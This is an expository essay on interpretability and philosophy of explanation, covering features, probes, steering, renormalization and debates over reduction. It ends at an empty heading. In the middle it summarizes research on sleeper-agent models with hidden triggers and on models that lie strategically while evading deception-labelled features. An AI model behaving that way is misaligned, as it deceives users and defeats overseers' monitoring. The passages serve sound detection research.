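# When a high-level description of a neural network is a genuine explanation

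## What a high-level description of a network is, and what it could explain

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The network behind a chatbot has billions of them. A training procedure repeatedly nudges each weight in whichever direction makes the output slightly better. The finished network works, but nobody knows quite how, so researchers describe it in other terms. They say that it has a feature for French text, that it runs a certain algorithm for addition, or that it has taken on a persona or pursues a goal. Each of these is a high-level description, an account that uses few variables and leaves out most of the weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of trained networks, produces many such descriptions. People disagree about whether they explain what a network does or merely summarize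 what has already been observed. Philosophers had much the same dispute about psychology and physics long before language models existed.

### From weights to features

The calculation runs in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The results are the layer's activations. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

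Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has thirteen variables, four of them inputs that can be 0 or 1. One unit in the next layer gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and another unit reverses these weights. Both units turn any negative result into zero. Inputs of 1 and 0 therefore produce activations of 1 and 0, while matching inputs make both activations zero. Another two units treat the third and fourth inputs the same way, and the remaining units combine the results. A high-level description of the whole network is that it checks whether each pair of inputs matches, and then whether the two answers agree.

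A language model has thousands of activations in a layer, and nobody designed them to have particular functions. Individual neurons mostly don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So researchers look for meaning in directions instead. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction is another list of the same length, and the dot product of the two lists measures how far the point lies along that direction.

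Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents "this text is in French". If an input produces the activations (2, 1, 3), we find the strength of the French feature by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. The activations (4, −3, 5) are larger in magnitude, but they give 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so the feature is absent. The strength depends on the first two neurons together, and neither represents French on its own.

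The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in this way. Its strong version covers all the features a network uses and is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version covers only some features, which makes it very hard to refute. Results also depend heavily on which features the researcher looks for. In a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, a search for "black piece" and "white piece" along straight directions succeeded only 62 to 75% of the time, while a search for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the test data.

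A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks encode many more features than they have neurons. Three dimensions have room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if only a few are active at a time. Superposition would account for neurons with mixed meanings, but Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training would favour such a neuron even without superposition. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

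The word "feature" is ambiguous: it can mean a vehicle, which is something inside the network, or the content that the vehicle represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction from the philosophy of mind. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a vehicle, and "French" is its content. A researcher can be right that a direction affects the model's behavior and wrong about what it represents.

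### Finding a feature and acting on it

The usual tool for finding directions nobody has specified beforehand is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the list of activations, b a fixed offset, each d a direction of length one, and each f the strength of that feature on the input in question. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstruction and also for the total of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ran from 512 features to 131,072, and they trained on 8 billion samples of activations.

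The training doesn't use labels such as "French" or "deception". A person or another language model adds them afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder works the way the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it may rebuild the activations by a different route. Bricken and colleagues themselves asked whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description" and took no firm position.

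To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects labelled examples and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The weights of a linear probe are a direction in activation space.

Steering changes the activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Adding three times the French direction to the earlier activations (2, 1, 3) gives (3.8, 3.4, 3), which raises the French reading from 2 to 5, and the later layers then use the changed activations. Subtracting twice the direction from the original gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), with a reading of zero. To find a direction for a behaviour such as refusing requests, researchers often average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding or removing this direction can change refusal a great deal. It can also fail on a slightly different task,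 and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers and between languages.

### What a description can be good for

A high-level description of a network can do any of four things. It can summarise what the model did, as in "the model refused most of the dangerous requests in the test set", which claims nothing beyond the recorded results. It can predict what the model will do with requests outside the test set. It can give people control over the model, as a steering direction does. It can also explain why the model refuses. A good explanation usually does the other three as well, so it is easy to assume that a description that does one of them is also an explanation.

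A method can predict a network's behaviour very well without explaining it. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for such models in 2024, as Barez and colleagues recount. They took activations on pairs of simple questions and answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes in one version and no in the other, and used the average difference as a direction. The detector separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where chance would give 50%, even though they had shown it neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector is useful, but its success does not show what makes the model misbehave.

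We can also control a model's behaviour without explaining it. A steering vector may change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering.

The account of explanation that fits this work best comes from the philosopher James Woodward, and Geiger and colleagues adopt it. On this account, explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it, which lets us answer questions about what would have happened under an intervention. In an intervention, someone sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding its usual causes, and lets everything downstream run. For example, if we hold the first two hidden units of the thirteen-variable network at zero and feed in 1 and 0, the rest of the network behaves exactly as it would if those inputs had matched. Someone could predict this from the one-sentence description,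 but not from a table of past inputs and outputs alone.

Correlation falls short of this because it doesn't establish what an intervention would do. A fuel gauge near empty is an excellent sign that a car will soon stop, but pushing the needle up by hand won't keep the car going. Similarly, an accurate probe may read information that the later layers never use. It may also have picked up something that only accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can even compute the property on its own. Researchers check by erasing the direction the probe reads, or by copying its value from one input to another, and then watching the output. A change in the output is evidence that the model uses the information, but the absence of a change is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

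### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a model lies in a series of tests, and a feature labeled "deception" is active whenever it lies. This is plausible, since Lee and colleagues list deception among the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

A realist concludes that the label picks out part of how the model deceives, a structure that existed before anyone looked and that the later layers use. The realist therefore firmly expects the feature to be active when the model misleads and inactive when it doesn't, even in untested situations such as haggling over a price or reporting on an experiment it has botched. Suppressing the feature should also make misleading rarer. An instrumentalist concludes only that the feature has accompanied lying on these tests, which is still useful for building a monitor that catches lies. The instrumentalist expects the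 pattern to hold in haggling to the extent that haggling resembles the tests, and would want to check. If the monitor failed there, the instrumentalist would build a better one, but the realist would also have to accept that some part of their account of the model was wrong.

The realist also has to say what the feature represents. On the standard definitions that Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert what one does not believe. A novelist who writes dialogue for a lying butler does neither, and a careful speaker can deceive using only true sentences. It is controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions in the required sense, but even setting that aside, the feature might track several things, such as talk about dishonesty, statements that the model represents as false, or something like an aim to mislead.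 Any of these would make it active in the tests. When the model writes the butler's dialogue, the feature should be active if it tracks either of the first two, but not if it tracks an aim to mislead. If the model misleads by leaving something out, we should expect activity only if the feature tracks that aim. The ‌direction would be real structure in the model in all three cases, so realism about it doesn't by itself show that the label is right.

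The findings on automatic labels are discouraging. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used published autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models to audit models that lied strategically. Features with deception labels were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which uses a close relative of the autoencoder, counts how often steering such features changed deceptive behaviour. Its feature list includes "secret", "reveal" and "confidentiality and secrecy", which look more like topics than aims. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes on autoencoder features from Gemma-2-27B generally detected deception no better than probes on the raw activations, though they sometimes did better where the pressure to lie overlapped with safety-related signals. A realist may be right that the mechanism exists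 and the labels have missed it, but then the reason to believe in it has to come from something other than the labels.

### One description, many mechanisms

There may also be no single mechanism to find. A model might deceive people in two or three ways that have nothing in common except the result. Philosophers of mind call this multiple realizability.

In 1967 Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share one physical-chemical state that occurs when and only when they are in pain. If many kinds of physical state can realize pain, then pain is not identical to any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that the argument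 is valid, so critics have had to attack the premises or change what they mean by reduction.

Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. He understood reduction to require bridge laws that pair each kind in psychology or economics with a kind in physics. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes his best-known example, in which a monetary exchange may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a check. Fodor agreed that every such exchange is a physical event. But the physical side of the bridge law would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics covers the things on that list as a group. Economics can therefore state generalisations about money even though physics has no kind that matches it.

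Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), accepted the premise but used it to question whether pain is a proper scientific kind. He compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the millions of green samples on record were jadeite, they would not support "jade is green" for nephrite, because evidence about one mineral does not carry over to the other. Kim asked why pain is any better than jade if it is as mixed a collection as Fodor says. He proposed local reductions, which would explain human pain by human neurobiology and any Martian pain by whatever mechanism produces it in Martians. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects the argument, which would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Fodor's reply included the question "So then, why is there anything except physics?",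 which Loewer (2009) used as a title.

Kim's point also applies to networks. If a model has two mechanisms for deceiving, and every lie in the tests came from the same one, then thousands of successful detections are no evidence about the other. But when a property has several realizers, what we learn from one can still hold for the others. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Heat still flows from the hotter body to the colder, whatever they are made of, so someone who learned this from gases would be right about solids. The number of realizers therefore can't explain why findings about temperature generalize in this way and findings about jade don't. Physicists have an unusually detailed account of one family of cases like temperature, in which materials with quite different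 molecules behave alike near a critical point.

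## How renormalization explains why different materials behave alike

As water heats up in a sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it grows denser. At water's critical point, 647 K (374 °C), the two reach the same density and the boundary between them disappears. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 304 K. Near their critical points, fluids with very different molecules follow the same numerical law, and so do some magnets. Physicists explain this agreement with the renormalization group, a method for describing a system at larger and larger scales.

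### One curve for eight fluids

In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of liquid and vapour for eight fluids, among them neon, xenon and methane. He divided each temperature by the fluid's critical temperature and each density by its critical density. In these units, as Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, recounts, all eight fluids fall on a single curve. The lecture notes *Law of corresponding states* give Guggenheim's formula for the gap between the two densities:

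(liquid density − vapour density) / critical density ≈ 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

Here T is the temperature and Tc is its critical value. At 1% below Tc, the gap is 3.5 × 0.215, or about 0.75 of the critical density, for all eight fluids. The gap halves when T is eight times closer to Tc.

The power in such a law is a critical exponent, and physicists call this one β. An older approach, mean-field theory, replaces the varying influence of a particle's neighbours with an average. It predicts β = 1/2, so going eight times closer to the critical point would shrink the gap by a factor of 2.8. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, notes that 1/2 clearly fails to fit Guggenheim's data, while 1/3 fits reasonably well.

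A uniaxial magnet, whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, loses its magnetization at its own critical temperature. Just below that temperature, the magnetization follows the same power law. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) gives the exponent β as about 0.33 for both fluids and uniaxial magnets.

For decades, however, fluids seemed to disagree slightly with the standard model of such magnets. The fluid data gave a β of 0.35, while the best calculations for the model now give about 0.325. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, trace the difference to measurements taken too far from the critical point. Measuring closer is hard because the fluid becomes so compressible that its own weight makes the bottom of the sample denser than the top. Hocken and Moldover used this variation in density. They shone light through the fluid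 and worked out the density at each height from the interference pattern, using a thermostat stable to about 20 millionths of a degree. They found values of β between 0.321 and 0.328 for xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride, and deliberately contaminating a sample did not change the result.

Some physicists still doubt that the match is exact. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites values of 0.34 to 0.36 for several fluids and 0.385 for heptane. Levelt Sengers and colleagues explained the old value of 0.35 by noting that the simple power law holds only very near the critical point, so fitting it to data from further away gives too high an exponent. The same explanation may apply to many of these newer values.

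### The procedure

Far from a critical point, a molecule's position is correlated only with those of its near neighbours. Closer to the critical point, the fluid contains droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour. The size of the largest droplets, roughly the correlation length, grows without limit as the fluid approaches the critical point. Because the fluctuations occur at many scales, we can't average over them at just one. Leo Kadanoff in 1966 and Kenneth Wilson in 1971 found a way to deal with them one scale at a time.

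The calculation starts from a Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of every possible arrangement of the parts. It contains adjustable numbers called couplings, such as the strength with which neighbouring atoms align. One round of renormalization then goes as follows:

1. Choose a scale, such as blocks three atoms wide.
2. Average out everything finer, so that one variable represents each block.
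3. Shrink all lengths by a factor of three, so that neighbouring blocks are as far apart as neighbouring atoms were.
4. Work out the couplings between the blocks.
5. Repeat, treating the blocks as the new atoms.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose applying renormalization to neural networks. They acknowledge that these networks have no scale as obvious as distance is for a magnet.

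We can picture a set of couplings as a point in a space with one dimension per coupling. Each round moves the point, and the path it takes is the flow. A fixed point is a set of couplings that a round leaves unchanged. All critical systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class and have the same critical exponents.

Near a fixed point, each round of renormalization multiplies each independent deviation from that point by a constant factor, written ℓ^y, where ℓ is the factor by which lengths shrink. A deviation is called relevant if y is positive, irrelevant if y is negative and marginal if y is zero. If ℓ = 3, five rounds increase a deviation of 0.001 to 0.243 when y = 1, and reduce a deviation of 0.5 to about 0.002 when y = −1. Whether a detail matters at large scales therefore depends much more on the sign of y than on the detail's initial size.

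### An example by hand

The same procedure works on random numbers, with no physics at all. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, uses it to derive the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent random variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, if their variance is finite. Take two independent copies of a random variable, add them and divide by the square root of 2:

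X′ = (X₁ + X₂) / √2

Adding is the coarse-graining step, because one number replaces two, and dividing is the rescaling step. The probability distribution of X takes the place of the Hamiltonian.

We can follow the distribution through its cumulants, a series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on that describe its shape. κ₁ is the mean and κ₂ the variance. When the variance is 1, κ₃ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and κ₄ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. The cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its nth cumulant by cⁿ. Adding the two copies therefore doubles κₙ, and dividing by √2 then divides it by 2^(n/2):

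κₙ′ = 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ

The mean grows by a factor of 1.41 at each step, so it is relevant. The variance stays the same, so it is marginal. The third cumulant is multiplied by 0.71 and the fourth by 0.5, and later ones shrink even faster, so all of these are irrelevant. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are zero, so a Gaussian with a mean of zero is a fixed point.

Compare two starting distributions that look nothing like a bell curve. An exponential variable, such as the waiting time until an atom decays, is never negative and has a long tail to the right. If we shift and scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its skewness is 2 and its excess kurtosis is 6. A fair coin flip, scored as +1 or −1, has the same mean and variance, but its skewness is 0 and its excess kurtosis is −2.

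| Steps | Copies combined | Skewness, exponential | Excess kurtosis, exponential | Excess kurtosis, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0625 | 0.006 | −0.002 |

After ten steps it is hard to tell which distribution we started with. If we had not subtracted the exponential's mean of 1, it would have grown to 32. We have to remove the mean to reach the fixed point, much as an experimenter has to tune the temperature to reach a critical point. The variance does not change, so we still have to get it from the individual variables to predict the spread of the sums.

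Irrelevant details still matter to someone who stops early or cares about rare events. After four steps, the exponential variable is more than three standard deviations above its mean about 0.54% of the time, four times the Gaussian rate of 0.13%.

Some distributions never approach the Gaussian. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), has a single central hump like the Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as either one, so adding them and dividing by √2 instead of 2 makes the distribution 1.41 times wider. Half of the values lie between −1 and 1 at the start, and after ten steps half lie between −32 and 32.

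Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) analyze other divisors in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*. Each divisor of the form 2^(1/α), for α above 0 and up to 2, has its own family of fixed points. Setting α = 2 makes the divisor √2 and gives the Gaussian, while α = 1 makes it 2 and gives the Cauchy. If the starting variable has finite variance, a divisor of 2 halves that variance at every step, and the distribution collapses towards a single value. Universality therefore has a boundary, which here depends on the tails of the starting distribution. A small sample may contain too few extreme values to show which side of the boundary a distribution is on.

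The central limit theorem also requires the variables to be independent, or nearly so, but the atoms of a magnet influence one another. Jona-Lasinio analyses a simplified magnet in which this influence extends over blocks of every size. Above the critical temperature, the sum over a large block still tends to a Gaussian. At the critical temperature, the sums fluctuate too strongly for division by √2 to give a stable limit. A larger divisor does give one, and for some forms of the interaction that limit is not Gaussian.

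### Block spins

The standard model of a uniaxial magnet is the Ising model. Each site on a grid holds a spin σ that is either +1 or −1, and the energy of an arrangement is

H = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − B Σ σᵢ

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all sites. J is the coupling that makes neighbours align, and B is an external magnetic field. Heat disrupts the alignment, so the behaviour depends on K = J/T, with temperature in suitable units.

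We can carry out the procedure exactly for a one-dimensional chain without a field. Summing over the possible values of every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind with a new coupling K′, where tanh K′ = (tanh K)². If tanh K starts at 0.9, it becomes 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. The coupling shrinks toward zero whatever finite value it starts from, so a long enough chain looks disordered at any temperature above zero and has no phase transition.

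In two dimensions Kadanoff divides a grid of 81 spins into nine blocks of nine. Each block gets a single new spin, which points the way most of the old ones did. Near the critical point, he argued, the blocks behave like ordinary Ising spins at a slightly different temperature and field. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and h the field, both as pure numbers. Then

t′ = ℓ^(y_t) t and h′ = ℓ^(y_h) h

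with ℓ = 3 in this case. Both exponents are positive, so both quantities are relevant.

We can now derive β. In d dimensions each block contains ℓ^d sites, and it follows that the magnetization per site, m, obeys

m(t) = ℓ^(y_h − d) m(ℓ^(y_t) t)

If we choose ℓ so that ℓ^(y_t) t = 1, the last factor becomes a constant and m is proportional to t^((d − y_h)/y_t), so β = (d − y_h)/y_t. In two dimensions, the exact values y_t = 1 and y_h = 15/8 give β = 1/8. In three dimensions, the approximate values y_t ≈ 1.59 and y_h ≈ 2.48 give β ≈ 0.33. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) points out that this is a strong prediction, because any real material in the two-dimensional Ising class must have β = 1/8, whatever its chemistry.

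Beyond one dimension, blocking also creates couplings that the original Hamiltonian lacked, for example between second neighbours. Wilson therefore included every kind of coupling that might occur and used the flow to find which ones matter. For systems with short-range forces, the universality class depends only on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, a quantity such as magnetization that is zero above the critical temperature and nonzero below it. Changing the relative strength of second-neighbour couplings shifts the critical temperature but does not change the critical exponent β.

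Changing the symmetry changes β. Levelt Sengers and colleagues list calculated values of 0.346 for three-dimensional magnets whose spins can turn within a plane (the XY model) and 0.365 for those whose spins can point in any direction (the Heisenberg model). A Heisenberg magnet whose spins slightly prefer one axis behaves like an ordinary Heisenberg magnet at first but crosses over to Ising behaviour very near the critical point. This preference is relevant however small it is, even though large chemical differences between materials can be irrelevant.

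Two systems can have similar exponents without belonging to the same class. Batterman groups superfluid helium with ordinary fluids because their measured values of β, 0.359 and 0.35, are close. Kadanoff, and Levelt Sengers and colleagues, place helium in the XY class because its order parameter has two components. The correlation-length exponent supports the XY classification. Its measured value for helium is 0.67, and theory gives 0.669 for the XY class and 0.630 for the Ising class.

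### Does the derivation cover fluids?

The block-spin calculation begins with a magnet, and Franklin (2018) argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* that it doesn't explain anything about xenon. He imagines a traveller who finds that in every house the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that it sends blood to the brain, and a third that it keeps the head cool. The traveller would still want to know why all the families do the same thing. Similarly, deriving β separately for each material would not explain why the values agree. To explain the agreement, we need to find something the materials have in common and show that it is enough to produce the shared behaviour.

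Physicists call block-spin methods real-space renormalization because they group neighbours in ordinary space. Franklin accepts that these methods predict exponents and show which details of an Ising magnet are irrelevant. But the details of a fluid never enter the calculation. The lattice gas is one way to bring them in. It divides space into cells that each contain one molecule (ρ = 1) or none (ρ = 0), and setting σ = 2ρ − 1 turns its energy into that of the Ising model. Franklin objects that the lattice gas is a crude picture of a real fluid, that physicists partly justify it by appealing to universality, and that renormalization plays no part in the translation.

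He thinks that field-theoretic renormalization does better. It starts from an order parameter φ that varies smoothly through space, such as the local magnetization or the local difference in density. The energy is the Landau-Ginzburg-Wilson Hamiltonian:

H = ∫ [½ζ²|∇φ|² + ½θφ² + (1/24)ηφ⁴] dᵈx

The term in ∇φ raises the energy of abrupt changes, and the other two set the energy of each value of φ. The details of a particular material would appear as extra terms in φ⁶, φ⁸ and so on. Franklin's rule is that, in d dimensions, a term of power p is relevant if p − d(p − 2)/2 is positive and irrelevant if it is negative. In three dimensions this quantity is 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and −1 for φ⁸, and it keeps falling for higher powers. More detailed calculations indicate that φ⁶, the borderline case, is also irrelevant. So all three-dimensional systems with a one-component order parameter should have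 the same exponents if their energy stays the same when φ changes sign. Franklin considers this a real explanation of universality because it identifies features the systems share and shows that these are enough to produce the common behavior.

Franklin admits that this explanation has gaps. Nobody has written down the irrelevant terms for the particular fluids in the class, so we cannot trace the flow of xenon and carbon dioxide to their common fixed point. He takes some reassurance from crossover, where physicists have matched terms in the Hamiltonian to physical details such as a preferred axis. But those terms are not irrelevant ones, so the support is indirect.

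Fluids also lack the required symmetry, since liquid and vapour are not mirror images. In Guggenheim's own data, the average of the liquid and vapour densities rises slowly as the temperature falls, whereas in a magnet the up and down states balance exactly. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, note that the power laws for fluids need extra corrections, absent in magnets, because of this asymmetry. Levelt Sengers and colleagues cite a 1972 result by Hubbard and Schofield that the asymmetry leaves the leading behaviour unchanged, which answers the objection fairly well.

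Batterman rejects Franklin's contrast. The field-theoretic Hamiltonian already omits the molecular details and has the symmetry built in, so he thinks it assumes the universality we want to explain. In his view, separate studies, including real-space ones, have to justify starting from that Hamiltonian. He is right that a complete explanation needs this step from molecules to the field φ. But the block-spin calculations he describes begin with spins on a lattice, so they don't supply the step for xenon either. Franklin's derivation at least states conditions that a fluid could meet, and we have independent reasons to describe a fluid near its critical point by a smoothly varying density.

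Xenon and carbon dioxide share the dimension and order parameter that fix their critical exponents, so measurements on one support predictions about the other. This distinguishes them from Kim's two kinds of jade. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the higher-level theory autonomous, because the argument that the other details don't matter starts from a lower-level description.

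## The dispute over whether universality makes higher-level explanation autonomous

The best-known argument that universality makes higher-level theories autonomous comes from Batterman, who starts with rainbows. Raindrops vary in size and shape from one shower to the next, depending on temperature and wind, yet rainbows always have the same pattern of spacings and intensities. An explanation of why one particular rainbow looks the way it does may well mention the drops in that shower, but Batterman doubts that such explanations, even taken together for every rainbow, would tell us how such different showers can all produce the same pattern.

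His argument about fluids and magnets has five steps:

1. Explaining why one system behaves as it does is a different task from explaining why many unlike systems behave alike.
2. Deriving each system's behaviour from its own molecules completes the first task but not the second.
3. Renormalization completes the second task, because it shows that the details in which the systems differ make no difference to the behaviour they share.
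4. Renormalization needs fixed points, which exist only for infinitely large systems, and every real system is finite.
5. So a theory of finitely many molecules cannot supply the explanation, and the higher-level explanation is autonomous.

Most of Batterman's critics accept the first step and attack one of the others.

### Deriving one case at a time

In 1983 the physicist Michael Fisher imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a whole piece of matter. Even if it gave the right critical exponent, Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, thought we would "still have no understanding of why this was the case". By "this" he meant that the exponent depends only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. We could run the program for xenon, methane and carbon dioxide and get the same exponent each time, but we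 still wouldn't know why the three agree.

Fisher is right about separate results, but the owner of such a computer could also change the inputs, for example by making the attraction between second neighbours a tenth stronger or lengthening the range of the forces, and see whether the exponent changed. On Batterman's own account, Kadanoff defined universality in much the same way. He added a parameter, λ, to the Hamiltonian that gradually turns one system into another, for example nickel at λ = 0 into iron at λ = 1. If the two systems belong to the same class, changing λ multiplies the variables by constants and leaves the form of the laws unchanged. If changing λ turns an Ising magnet into a Heisenberg magnet, the exponents change. Every value of λ gives a microscopic description, so Kadanoff's test compares lower-level systems with one another. Separate derivations leave Batterman's second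 question open, but that doesn't show that the lower-level theory can't answer it.

Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, deny that universality raises any new difficulty for reduction. They regard it as simply multiple realizability, since many different materials can have the same value of β. They defend Ernest Nagel's 1961 account of reduction, on which one theory reduces to a second if we can deduce the first theory's laws from the second together with bridge laws, which define the first theory's terms in the second's vocabulary. Nagel allowed the deduced laws to differ slightly from the originals. For example, Galileo's law makes a falling stone's acceleration constant, whereas Newton's theory implies that it increases slightly as the stone nears the ground.

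Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, argues that renormalization fits this account unusually well because the coarse-graining procedure serves as the bridge laws. His main case is particle physics. Theories that differ at very short distances can make nearly the same predictions at the distances physicists can probe, because some interactions weaken at longer distances. At L times the shortest distance considered, the strength of such an interaction has fallen by a factor of L^D, where D is a positive number that depends on the interaction. With D = 2, it is a million times weaker at a thousand times the distance. The same procedure applies to many starting theories, so Butterfield gets a family of related reductions. This is a good answer to the complaint that reductionists can only proceed case by case.

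Nagel also required the lower-level side of a bridge law to play some role in the lower-level theory, which rules out Fodor's long lists joined by "or". This requirement is a serious obstacle to reducing money, but a much less serious one for critical fluids, because physicists can identify something the fluids' Hamiltonians have in common, which is that they all flow to the same fixed point. Universality therefore makes a weaker case against reduction than money does.

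For multiple realizability in general, Butterfield and Bouatta rely on a 1999 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Batterman (2014), in *Reduction and Multiple Realizability*, replies that Sober's treatment misses the point of the idea. Franklin, in *Multiple Realisation Explained*, agrees with Sober that a reductionist can explain multiple realization, but thinks that doing so takes an explanatory strategy Sober doesn't provide.

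Physicists were trying to explain why critical exponents vary with dimension and symmetry but not with chemistry. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, point out that the older mean-field theory already implied that different materials share their exponents. But it implied too much agreement, since it gives the same β in two dimensions as in three.

### Shared properties and caricatures

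Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, accepts that renormalization explains universality but thinks it does so in an everyday way, by identifying what different things that behave alike have in common. Fluids and uniaxial magnets have the same number of dimensions and the same order parameter symmetry, which account for their shared exponents.

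Batterman objects that an explanation must also show why the shared properties it names are the ones that matter. He has a point, since Guggenheim's eight fluids are also all gases at room temperature, and that doesn't explain why they fall on one curve. But Reutlinger can use the renormalization argument too. If he names the shared properties and then shows that they are sufficient, as Franklin requires, he meets Batterman's demand and is still explaining by common properties.

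A similar disagreement arises over minimal models, which leave out so much that they are closer to caricatures than to descriptions. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such models don't explain by resembling real systems. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a simulation in which particles move along a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Averaged over many grid points, the particles' flow through a pipe matches that of a real liquid, with speed highest in the middle and falling along a parabola towards the walls.

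No real molecules move on a hexagonal grid. Batterman and Rice think the model works because renormalization puts it in the same universality class as real fluids. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defends minimal models in the same way for real systems whose causes and mechanisms are known to differ. Batterman and Rice add that the renormalization argument answers three questions which a list of common features leaves open:

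- why the shared features (in this example locality, conservation and symmetry) are necessary for the behaviour
- why the remaining details are irrelevant
- why such different systems have these features in common

In 2015 the philosopher Marc Lange published three objections to the minimal model account of explanation. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets them out and tries to answer them. First, if belonging to the same universality class lets a model explain water, it should also let water explain the model, but scientists don't use real water to explain simulations. Second, belonging to the class is itself a property that the model and water share, so the account becomes one that explains by shared properties, the kind it was supposed to replace. Third, an explanation doesn't have to explain its own premises. A symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why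 the fluid has that symmetry.

The reply to the complaint about water and the model is that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, so neither the water nor the model is supposed to explain the other. This reply works, but it means that the model no longer explains anything by itself and the renormalization argument provides the whole explanation. The complaint about common properties is harder to answer, because all members of the class share the property of flowing to a particular fixed point.

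Lange is partly right about premises. Anyone who explains a shared exponent by symmetry has to show that symmetry matters and chemistry doesn't. Otherwise, the explanation is no better than saying "they are all gases". But they don't have to explain how xenon came to have the symmetry.

### Fixed points and infinite systems

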